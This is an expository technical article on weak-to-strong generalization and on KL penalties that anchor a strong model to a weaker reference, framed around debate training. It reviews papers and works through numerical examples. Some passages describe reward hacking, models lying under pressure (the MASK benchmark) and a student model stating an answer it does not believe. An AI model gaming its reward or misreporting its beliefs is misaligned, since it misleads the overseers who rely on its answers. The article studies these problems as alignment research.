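# Strong Students, Weak Supervisors and Weak Reference Models: Whether Anchoring to a Weaker Model Limits Accuracy

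## Weak supervisors, weak reference models and the question that links them

A weaker language model can help train a stronger one in two ways. It can write the labels the stronger model learns from, or it can serve as a fixed reference model, with the stronger model penalised for departing from it. A stronger model trained on the weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than the weaker model, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. It is less clear how much a penalty for departing from a much weaker model would limit the stronger model's accuracy, because developers usually use an earlier version of the same model as the reference, and that version has about the same knowledge.

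Suppose a developer trains a strong model by debate, a method proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Two models argue over an answer, a judge decides which is right, and that decision sets the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes a version in which one language model proposes a solution to a maths problem, a second attacks it, and a third judges whether it is correct. Suppose the developer also adds a penalty that keeps the proposing model close to an older model, which knows less mathematics but which the developer has good reason to think is honest. On one problem, the older model assigns 90% probability to 12 and 10% to the correct answer, 17. Can the strong model still learn to answer 17?

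There are two reasons to want such a penalty. The first is specific to debate. Irving and colleagues worried that training might cycle. Both debaters would learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there were none left to expose, and then one would go back to lying and win for a while. A penalty for moving away from an honest model would discourage that return to lying. The second reason applies to any training by reward. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) lists cases in which a learner scored well in ways its designers did not want, including a simulated humanoid that was supposed to walk but developed bizarre movements instead. A debater that can fool its judge could also score well in an unwanted way.

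### Learning from weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built the first arrangement at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They created the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on correct labels. The supervisor then labelled a held-out set of examples, and a larger pretrained model, the strong student, learned the task from those labels alone. The researchers separately fine-tuned the large model on correct labels and used its accuracy as a ceiling, an estimate of the model's full ability on the task.

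Nothing in this training corrects the supervisor, so if the student does better, the extra accuracy has to come from what the student learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues therefore describe the weak labels as a way to draw out knowledge that the student already has.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a supervisor at 88%, a student at 89% and a ceiling of 90% also give 0.5. One can apply the same ratio to a penalty by replacing the supervisor's accuracy with the older model's and using the strong model's accuracy with correct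 rewards and no penalty as the ceiling.

A supervisor's labels can be hard or soft. A hard label names one class, which for the maths problem would be "12". A soft label gives a probability for each class, here 0.9 for 12 and 0.1 for 17, so it also shows how uncertain the supervisor is. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for 22 language datasets, which they converted to two-way choices. For chess puzzles, they used the weak model's move at temperature 0, where a model always picks its top choice. This amounts to a hard label.

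### Paying to depart from a weak reference

In the second arrangement a reward carries the information about which answers are good, and the weak model enters only through the penalty. The strong model (still "the student" below, although nobody hands it labels) learns to

maximise E[reward] − β · KL(student || reference)

The first term is the average reward over answers that the student itself writes. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of the reference model, and the coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model can increase its reward, but incurs a penalty for raising the probability of responses to which the reference gave low probability. A very large β keeps the student close to the reference. As β falls toward zero, the student concentrates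 on the responses that earn the most reward among those to which the reference gives some probability. The objective also has an exact solution, which reweights the reference's answers according to their reward.

This is the standard formula of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the debate example uses an unusual reference. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the standard reference is a frozen copy of the model, taken either after pretraining or after fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Either way, it is the same network at an earlier stage. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), one purpose of the penalty is to prevent reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward) by keeping the model near a capable reference. A weak reference does not fit that description. The formula still permits one because, as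 *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes, the reference need not be the student's own starting point. The same paper cites several works that report better performance with β set to zero, so a developer who keeps the penalty probably has a goal other than accuracy, such as honesty in the debate example.

### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, KL(P || Q) is the sum, over all outcomes, of P's probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. It is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it generally differs from KL(Q || P).

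The maths problem has two outcomes, 12 and 17, and the older model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Take first a student that has moved to even odds. With the student's distribution first,

KL(student || reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

With the older model's distribution first,

KL(reference || student) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

Throughout, forward KL means the order with the weak model first, and reverse KL means the order with the student first.

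Forward and reverse KL are close when the student gives 12 and 17 equal probability, but not when it becomes certain of 17. Reverse KL is then ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30 nats, while forward KL is infinite because the student gives no probability to an answer that the weak model gave 90%. Conversely, if the weak model had given 17 no probability, reverse KL would be infinite for any student that gave 17 some probability, while forward KL would stay finite for a student that kept some probability on 12. The objective above penalizes reverse KL, so the probability that the weak reference gives the right answer matters most for the strong model.

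Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 for the answer 17 and 0 for 12. A student that copies the older model gets an average reward of 0.1 and no penalty. A student that always answers 17 gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2.30β. At β = 0.1, the second student nets 0.77, compared with 0.1 for copying. At β = 1, it nets −1.30, so copying is the better of the two policies. The same weak reference can therefore be a minor or a serious obstacle, depending on β, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

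Training on weak labels usually uses the other direction, forward KL. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* that cross-entropy, the usual loss for soft labels, equals forward KL plus a quantity that the student cannot change, so minimising one minimises the other. Forward KL pushes the student to spread its probability over every answer that the weak model gave some probability. Reverse KL lets the student settle on some of the answers that the weak model rated likely and drop the rest. Yao and colleagues argue that this suits weak supervision, because the student can follow the supervisor where it is confident and disregard its noisier guesses. Their argument depends on the weak model's confident predictions being mostly right, and in the maths example the older model is confident of a wrong answer, 12.

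*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) separates two choices that are easy to confuse, the direction of the KL and the text used to compare the models. A developer can compare the two models on text from the weak model, the student or a fixed dataset, and can use either direction with each. The penalised objective pairs reverse KL with the student's own text, so the weak model has to assign probabilities to arguments it might never have written.

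| | Weak labels | Weak reference |
|---|---|---|
| What tells the student which answer is good | The weak model's labels | A reward, such as a judge's verdict |
| Role of the weak model | Supplies the whole training signal | Sets a price on departures |
| Direction of KL | Forward, for soft labels | Reverse |
| Text on which the comparison runs | A fixed set of examples | Answers that the student writes |

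The two-outcome example also leaves out length. A real answer runs to hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), and according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, developers in practice apply the penalty token by token. If a student's wording differs from the older model's by 0.02 nats per token, the penalty for a 500-token argument totals 10 nats, more than four times the penalty for changing 12 to 17. The penalty applies to both new conclusions and new phrasing, without distinguishing between them.

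### Honest but ignorant, or knowledgeable and uncertain

The reason for anchoring a strong model to a weak one comes from the difference between honesty and accuracy. Burns and colleagues call a model honest if it reports what it believes to be true, and truthful if what it reports is true. The older model in the example is honest but wrong, because it believes the answer is 12 and says so. A model that knows the answer is 17 but says 12 because the judge prefers that answer is lying.

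The literature on debate does not always separate honesty from correctness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe, and it defines honesty as outputting correct answers. This definition suits the argument, which needs a limit on errors of every kind. But it rules out models that are honest and ignorant, and the case for a weak reference depends on such models existing. From here on, honesty has the sense that Burns and colleagues give it.

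There is evidence that more accurate models are not necessarily more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first asked models about a factual matter in a setting that gave them a motive to say something false, then asked about it neutrally to establish what they believed. It counted a contradiction between the two answers as a lie, whether or not the belief was correct. None of the 30 models tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, and the test covers only lies under pressure. Ren and colleagues attribute the higher honesty scores largely to design decisions and fine-tuning, so the downward trend is not inevitable, but the results do show that a developer cannot infer a model's honesty from how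 much it knows.

The other half of the problem is checking whether the reference model is honest. A developer can compare a weak model's statements with facts that people already know, and can ask whether it had any reason to say something else. This is much harder for a model that knows more than its overseers, and Buhl and colleagues argue that debate is needed because such a model's answers can't be checked directly. Confidence in a reference model's honesty therefore tends to be highest when the model knows least. A more knowledgeable reference would give more probability to 17 and penalize it less if it is honest, but if it is dishonest, the penalty will discourage the student from correcting its lies. If a reference puts 99% on a convenient falsehood, a student that is certain of the truth receives a penalty of 4.6 nats, and the penalty is the same if the reference has made an honest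 mistake.

An honest reference model does not guarantee an honest student, either. If the strong model has worked out that the answer is 17 but gives the older model's answer of 12 because the penalty for answering 17 is too high, it no longer reports what it believes. On questions that the reference model can't answer correctly, too strong a penalty therefore makes the student both less accurate and less honest.

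### Two possible answers

A weak reference model may leave room for higher accuracy, much as weak labels do. Burns and colleagues found that students outperformed their supervisors in nearly all the settings they tried, with only the supervisor's flawed labels as a signal. The debate example looks easier in this respect, because there is also a judge's verdict, which favours 17 if the judge is any good. The older model also gave 17 a 10% chance, so the penalty for becoming certain of 17 is finite.

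The other possibility is that matching a whole distribution constrains a model more tightly than matching labels does. A soft label in a two-way task is a single number per question, while a penalty on text compares the probabilities of every possible next token at every position. The success with weak labels also depends on the student failing to match them. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels would end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero, but their students trained only briefly on limited data. A penalty stays in force for as long as training lasts. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) take the pessimistic view that training a student to match a weaker teacher's token probabilities on the student's own text "bounds the student at the teacher's level". They offer this as a premise for their own method,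 though, and they are referring to training in which the match is the entire objective, with no reward to pull the student away from the teacher.

The outcome therefore depends largely on what counteracts the pull of the weak model. The student's prior knowledge does this when it trains on weak labels, and keeping training short helps. Under a penalty, the reward has to do it, so it must score 17 correctly and be large enough, relative to β, to outweigh the penalty for departing from the weak model.

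## Strong students trained on labels from weaker models

Burns and colleagues first saw students outperform their supervisors in experiments on three quite different tasks, and the size of the gain varied a lot between tasks. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. The largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, so some students were paired with much weaker supervisors.

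The first task was the set of 22 language datasets covering commonsense reasoning, ethics, sentiment and similar subjects. The researchers split each multiple-choice question into several items of the form "is this answer correct?" and balanced the classes so that guessing scores 50%. The student trained on soft labels for up to two epochs (passes through the data), and the researchers used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop.

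For chess, the model received the moves of a game up to a puzzle position and generated the next move. Only the best move counted as correct. The supervisor and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles for five epochs, and the student used hard labels. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the larger students had learned some chess before training on the labels.

The third task, which came from the training of ChatGPT, was to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. A model that does this is called a reward model, and developers use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The supervisor again gave soft labels, in this case the probability that the second reply was better, and the student trained on each comparison once.

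### Results of plain fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels worked best on the language datasets. PGR stayed above 20% even with very weak supervisors, rose with the size of both supervisor and student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the reverse of the pattern on the language datasets. When the smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next in a chain of intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off.

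On reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. This is the least encouraging result for debate, because a reward model does much the same job as a debate judge. Burns and colleagues list the contrast with the language datasets as an open question. They found that PGR rose by 10 to 20 points if the student first learned to predict the text of the dialogues, without any preference labels.

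PGR can still be low with newer models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on a chat dataset. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Several copies of Claude then worked on the problem for another five days and reached 0.97. However, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results did not carry over to production.

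### Students that end up worse than they began

PGR measures the student against its supervisor, not against the same model before training. Burns and colleagues also tested their chess models zero-shot, meaning without any fine-tuning. In some cases, a strong student trained on labels from a much weaker supervisor chose worse moves than the same model had chosen zero-shot.

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, on step-by-step solutions written by weaker models. Before this training, the student solved 60.2% of the problems in a test set from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The weakest teacher, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved 32.2%. After the student trained on all of this teacher's solutions, its score fell to 52.0%.

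Although the student had lost 8.2 points, it did quite well by a measure like PGR. Yuan and colleagues use the student's accuracy after reinforcement learning, 80.2%, as the ceiling, and the student had recovered 41% of the gap between its teacher and that ceiling. The loss disappeared with a better teacher, a model of 1.5 billion parameters that solved 59.0% of the problems by itself, and the student rose to 71.2%. Throwing out solutions with wrong final answers also helped, bringing the weakest teacher's student up to 69.2%, but this requires knowing the correct answers.

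Similarly, if an anchored model starts out more accurate than its weak reference, the penalty can lower its accuracy unless the reward makes up for the drop.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

An experiment by Burns and colleagues fairly directly supports the idea that weak labels draw out what the student learned in pretraining. They fitted a simple linear classifier to the student's internal activations, using correct labels. On the pretrained model, the classifier averaged 72% accuracy over a subset of the language tasks. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the classifier averaged 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations. The classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the activations still contained correct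 information that those answers did not reflect.

The gain lasts only while the student imitates its supervisor imperfectly, and overfitting reduces it. Overfitting usually means memorising particular training examples over repeated passes, but a student of a weak supervisor can overfit during the first pass, because the supervisor's errors follow patterns that recur in new examples. This happened mainly when the supervisor was much smaller than the student. Accuracy on the true labels often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of the first pass. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

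To measure how much accuracy the students gained and then lost during training, Burns and colleagues used the true labels to find the point at which each student was most accurate. On the language datasets, stopping there raised PGR by about 15 points over the end of training, and by about 10 points over stopping according to the weak labels. On reward modelling, it added about 5 points. A developer with only weak labels couldn't use this method, because finding the best stopping point requires the true labels.

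The number of weak labels also matters. In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a weak network trained on 5,000 correct labels supervised a stronger one. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted every label and was about as accurate on new data as its supervisor. With 2,000, it was more accurate than the supervisor. With 20,000, it did well early on, then got worse as training continued.

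Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, especially on questions that the supervisor got wrong, even though larger students have more capacity to reproduce a supervisor's errors. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. In their tests, students also gained more when the errors were harder to imitate.

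They warn that this may make their results too optimistic. A future model trained on a vast amount of human writing may be able to predict a human supervisor's mistakes easily, and could then learn to repeat them.

### How agreement limits accuracy

There is a simple limit on how far a student can get ahead of a supervisor with which it mostly agrees. Take a set of test questions. Let a be the share that the student gets right and the supervisor gets wrong, and let b be the share where it is the other way round. On every other question both are right or both are wrong, so those questions add nothing to the difference between them:

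student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = a − b ≤ a ≤ rate of disagreement

The last step holds because the two models must disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong. The student's accuracy can therefore exceed the supervisor's by at most the rate at which they disagree.

Suppose a supervisor is 60% accurate and the student agrees with it on 80% of questions. The student can be at most 80% accurate, and only if it is right every time they disagree. On yes-or-no questions, one of the two must be right whenever they differ, so a student that is right in three out of four disagreements gains 15 points and loses 5, which leaves it at 70%. If it is right in only half, it is just as accurate as the supervisor. In chess, both models can pick different bad moves, and those disagreements don't improve the student's accuracy.

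The same numbers also put a lower bound on how many errors the student has copied. The supervisor is right on 60% of questions, so a perfect student would agree with it exactly 60% of the time. This student agrees with it on 80%, so they share a wrong answer on at least 20% of questions, or half of the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors after plain fine-tuning. Agreement was consistently high on all three tasks, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Where it was higher, the student must have copied some of the supervisor's errors, so its own accuracy was below 100%. Adding the confidence loss, a training term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, reduced agreement, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

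The derivation doesn't depend on how the student learned, so the limit also applies to a strong model anchored to a weak reference. If the penalty is strong enough that the model gives the reference's answer on 95% of questions, the model can be at most 5 percentage points more accurate than the reference, however good the reward is.

### Supervisors that know different things

Earlier work had left unclear why some tasks yield much larger gains than others. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked at how similar the supervisor and student were before training. They paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the language tasks, for 180 runs. They used the confidence loss in every run, so their results don't describe plain fine-tuning.

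Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree often whether or not they have anything else in common. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Goel and colleagues correct for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

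If the two 90% models agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of their top answers, but applies the same correction.

Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant. Goel and colleagues note that they have not shown causation, because nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also making it worse.

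The average accuracies across all the runs were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also had everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 0.46, close to the earlier results. But the supervisor was more accurate than the untrained student, because it had already learned the task from correct labels. More than half of the student's 7.4-point improvement only brought it level with the supervisor.

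To separate what the student learned from the supervisor from what it already knew, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels answered them correctly. When the supervisor was wrong and the correctly trained student was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it avoided most of the supervisor's errors that it had the knowledge to spot. When the supervisor was right and the correctly trained student was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to knowledge the student gained from the supervisor, but some may just reflect variation between training runs, since two runs of the same model rarely fail on exactly the same questions.

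A small model can therefore be right about things a large one gets wrong, so a weak reference might occasionally move a strong model toward a correct answer. Such cases may become rarer, though. Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, and they expect this to reduce what models can gain from each other's labels.

### Removing the supervisor's mistakes

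In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used full written solutions to maths problems, which are closer to the arguments in a debate than yes-or-no labels are. The problems came from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B, and a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model supervised a 67-billion-parameter one.

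Plain fine-tuning gave a PGR of 7% on GSM8K and 36% on MATH for Llama 3, and 51% and 66% for Deepseek. The 7% is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy. The reported accuracies imply that the Llama supervisor was only about 5.6 points below the ceiling on GSM8K, so the student gained 0.4 points, and a one-point change in the student's accuracy would have moved PGR by about 18 percentage points.

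Shi and colleagues attribute the low figures to the strong student fitting wrong labels too well. To fix this, they had the supervisor answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it answered consistently. This raised PGR to 99% and 113% for Llama 3 and to 83% and 120% for Deepseek. PGR can exceed 100% because its ceiling is the accuracy achieved with one kind of training, and other training data can produce higher accuracy.

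Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate but also removed hard questions. As the threshold rose, average difficulty on a five-level scale fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Past a certain threshold, the student got worse. Shi and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which the student, by then more accurate than its supervisor, answered the discarded questions. They kept the answers it gave consistently and trained the original strong model on these and the filtered labels from the first stage. PGR rose again, to between 90% and 127%. When they kept all of the student's answers without checking for consistency, accuracy on GSM8K stayed the same or fell.

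These are the best results over several thresholds, and the best threshold varied between tasks. A developer without true labels would have trouble finding it.

Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate, perhaps because such a severe cut removed too many of the hard examples. *Trust Functions* (2026) had much more success with a filter that predicts from the weak model's internal states whether each label is correct. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the labels that passed this filter matched students trained on true labels, and sometimes did better.

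These results suggest that wrong labels cause much of the shortfall in plain fine-tuning, and that a developer can often identify them. The standard KL penalty has no filter for the reference model's errors, since it applies the same β whether the reference is right or wrong on a question.

### Equally accurate supervisors can produce different students

Two supervisors with the same accuracy may not be equally useful. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for a simple kind of student, one that predicts a number by fitting adjustable weights to a fixed set of features. Such a student can't reproduce every pattern. Some of the supervisor's error is of a kind that it can copy, and the rest is beyond its reach. With errors measured as mean squared error, and in the simplest case of one supervisor and a student that finds the best fit its features allow:

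supervisor's error = copyable part + uncopyable part

student's error = floor + copyable part

The floor is the error the student would have if it were trained on correct labels. The student beats its supervisor whenever the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot copy is larger than the floor.

In an example from Li and Cai, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the student's minimum error is 2 and the supervisor's error divides into parts of 4 and 1. A student that can copy only the smaller part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the supervisor's. One that can copy only the larger part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher.

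A developer can't tell the two situations apart from the models' predictions alone. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors make identical predictions, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the cases. Yet training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one case and increases it by 1 in the other. The developer needs some correct labels to decide, but perhaps not many, because the number depends on how many supervisors are being compared, not on how complex the student's features are.

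In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. All of this is for linear students and synthetic data. Li and Cai leave to future work whether accuracy is as poor a guide in practice.

Their linear student also differs from a language model in that more weak labels won't remove its lead, because no amount of data can teach it an error it can't represent. A language model's lead can shrink as it gets more labels, and the same is probably true of a strong model anchored to a weak reference. The strong model can likely learn to match a smaller model's probabilities, and it will never run out of examples because it writes the text on which the two are compared.

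## Letting the student's own beliefs outweigh the weak signal

Filtering weak labels, as Shi and colleagues did, removes some of the supervisor's mistakes before training starts. A developer can instead keep every label and let the student overrule some of them. Burns and colleagues did this with the confidence loss, and later researchers found other ways to give the student's own knowledge more weight. Each method could be adapted to loosen a penalty for departing from a weak reference model, but most would also weaken the protection against lying that the penalty is meant to provide.

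### How the confidence loss works

In plain fine-tuning, the student's target on each question is the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, the target is a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's hardened prediction

The hardened prediction is the student's current probability rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets its weight. Burns and colleagues used an α of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised α steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, so the student initially learned mostly from the supervisor.

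Suppose the supervisor gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.6. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so with α at 0.75 the target is

0.25 · 0.3 + 0.75 · 1 = 0.825

Plain fine-tuning would have pulled the student down from 0.6 toward 0.3. The confidence loss moves it up, toward the right answer. The rounding is essential because if the mixture used the student's unrounded 0.6, the target would be 0.525, and the student would still move toward the supervisor, only more slowly.

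The student's probability in this example has to stay above the rounding threshold through the early part of training. While α is below about 0.43, the target is lower than 0.6, so training pulls the student toward the supervisor's label. For a large student, α reaches that level about 11% of the way through training. If the student's probability has fallen below the threshold by then, it rounds to 0, and the same formula pushes the student toward the wrong answer.

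With a threshold of 0.5 and α at 0.75, the target for the true class is at least 0.75 whenever the student favours that class, whatever the supervisor's label is. After the warm-up, therefore, the label on a question can no longer reverse the student's answer to that question by itself. Labels on other questions can still reverse it, because training on one question changes the weights that the student uses on all the others.

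### A wrong student becomes more certain

The formula is the same whichever model is right. Suppose the supervisor gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.4. The student's prediction now rounds to 0, so the target is 0.25 · 0.7, or 0.175. Plain fine-tuning would have corrected the student's mistake, but the confidence loss reinforces it.

The method therefore preserves disagreements whether the student or the supervisor is right. On a yes-or-no task, it helps if the student is right in more than half of them. That is more likely when the student is much more capable than its supervisor and has already worked out what the task is.

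A student trained partly on its own predictions may also settle on one answer for everything. Burns and colleagues guarded against this by moving the threshold so that exactly half of the examples in each batch rounded to 1. This suited their datasets, which had roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If only 20% of the answers in a batch were correct, rounding half of them to "correct" would mislabel at least 30% of the batch. In such cases, they advise estimating the proportions from the weak model's predictions. The balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, though it helped significantly in a few.

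The balancing also limits where a developer can use the confidence loss, because Burns and colleagues consider it practical only for tasks with a small number of classes. That rules out the open-ended arguments of a debate. They briefly tried an alternative that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch and that they thought might suit generated text. It multiplies the supervisor's and student's probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the supervisor at 0.3 and the student at 0.6, the target is 0.39, so the student moves toward the supervisor, but less far than under plain fine-tuning. A student at 0.99 would have a target of 0.98 and would hardly move. This product loss did better than plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but much worse than the confidence loss.

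### When the confidence loss helped

The largest gains came where the supervisor was weakest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language datasets rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

The student also overfitted less. When the gap between the two models was large, stopping training at the best point according to the true labels added only about 5 points to PGR, compared with 15 under plain fine-tuning. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

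With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also didn't help, or did harm, on some datasets where the supervisor and student were close in size, and on some where larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels. In both situations the student's predictions are probably not much better than the supervisor's, so there is little reason to reinforce them.

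A large gap isn't always enough, though. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained Qwen-14B on labels from two supervisors, GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It tested the student on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA). The table gives PGR in percent. Reverse KL and the selective method are two other ways to train on the same labels.

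| Supervisor and dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 48.1 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 31.4 | 44.6 |

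On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss left the student 2.7 points less accurate than its supervisor. With the stronger supervisor, the loss helped on the same dataset, the opposite of what Burns and colleagues' results would predict. One possible explanation is that the student learned too little about the task from GPT-2, which was only 65% accurate, during the warm-up and then reinforced its own bad guesses. The product loss did better here than in the original tests. It came within 5 points of the confidence loss in five of the six comparisons and beat it by 15 in the other.

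A developer could loosen a reference penalty in a similar way, by measuring the student's distance from a mixture of 25% reference model and 75% current student. In the maths example, the older model gives the correct answer, 17, a probability of 0.1. If the student is certain of 17, the mixture gives that answer a probability of 0.775, and the penalty falls from 2.30 nats to 0.25. But no answer could then incur a penalty of more than ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29 nats, because the mixture always gives an answer at least three quarters of the probability that the student gives it. This limit would also apply to confident lies, so the penalty would no longer do much to keep the student honest.

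### Reading the supervisor's uncertainty

Reversing the cross-entropy loss gives the student more freedom without adding its own predictions to the target. Yao and colleagues compared the usual loss with the reversed one, in which the student's probabilities weight the logarithms of the supervisor's probabilities.

The difference is clearest when the supervisor gives each class a probability of 0.5. Ordinary cross-entropy then pulls the student toward 0.5 as well, even if a confident prediction is justified. Reverse cross-entropy exerts no pull, because its value is the same whatever the student predicts. It also distinguishes more sharply between confident and uncertain labels. For a student that predicts 0.6, ordinary cross-entropy pulls about twice as hard toward a label of 0.01 as toward a label of 0.3, while reverse cross-entropy pulls more than five times as hard.

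Yao and colleagues found that reverse KL and reverse cross-entropy produced better students than the usual losses. The reverse version did better, too, when they combined it with the extra confidence term from the original experiments. Reverse KL also beat plain fine-tuning in all six comparisons by Lang and colleagues, by 1.6 to 16.1 points of PGR.

The penalty for departing from a reference model already uses reverse KL, so an anchored student gets some of this benefit. If the reference gives two answers equal probability, the student can become certain of either for a penalty of only 0.69 nats. The student loses this benefit when the reference is confidently wrong.

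### Following the supervisor only when the student doesn't know

The confidence loss applies the same α to every question. Lang and colleagues instead tried to predict which questions the student could answer and used the supervisor's labels only on the rest.

The student learned to estimate the probability that it knows an answer, called P(IK) for "I know". It first answered questions from a dataset with known correct answers. Each question was then labeled by whether the student had answered it correctly, and the student was trained to predict that label. On science questions, a 14-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 99.6% for a question about the disease that results from unregulated cell division, and about 13% for one that wrongly called the movement of tectonic plates "continental shift".

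During training on the actual task, the student used its own answer as the label when P(IK) exceeded 0.8. Otherwise, it used a mix of 90% the weak label and 10% an average of the labels on other questions in the batch, with more similar questions weighted more heavily.

The method had the highest PGR in all six comparisons. With the Qwen supervisor, removing the P(IK) step lowered PGR from 44.6% to 21.1% on CosmosQA, about the same as plain fine-tuning, and from 70.8% to 63.1% on SciQ. Removing the adjustment to the weak labels lowered PGR less on all three datasets than removing the P(IK) step did.

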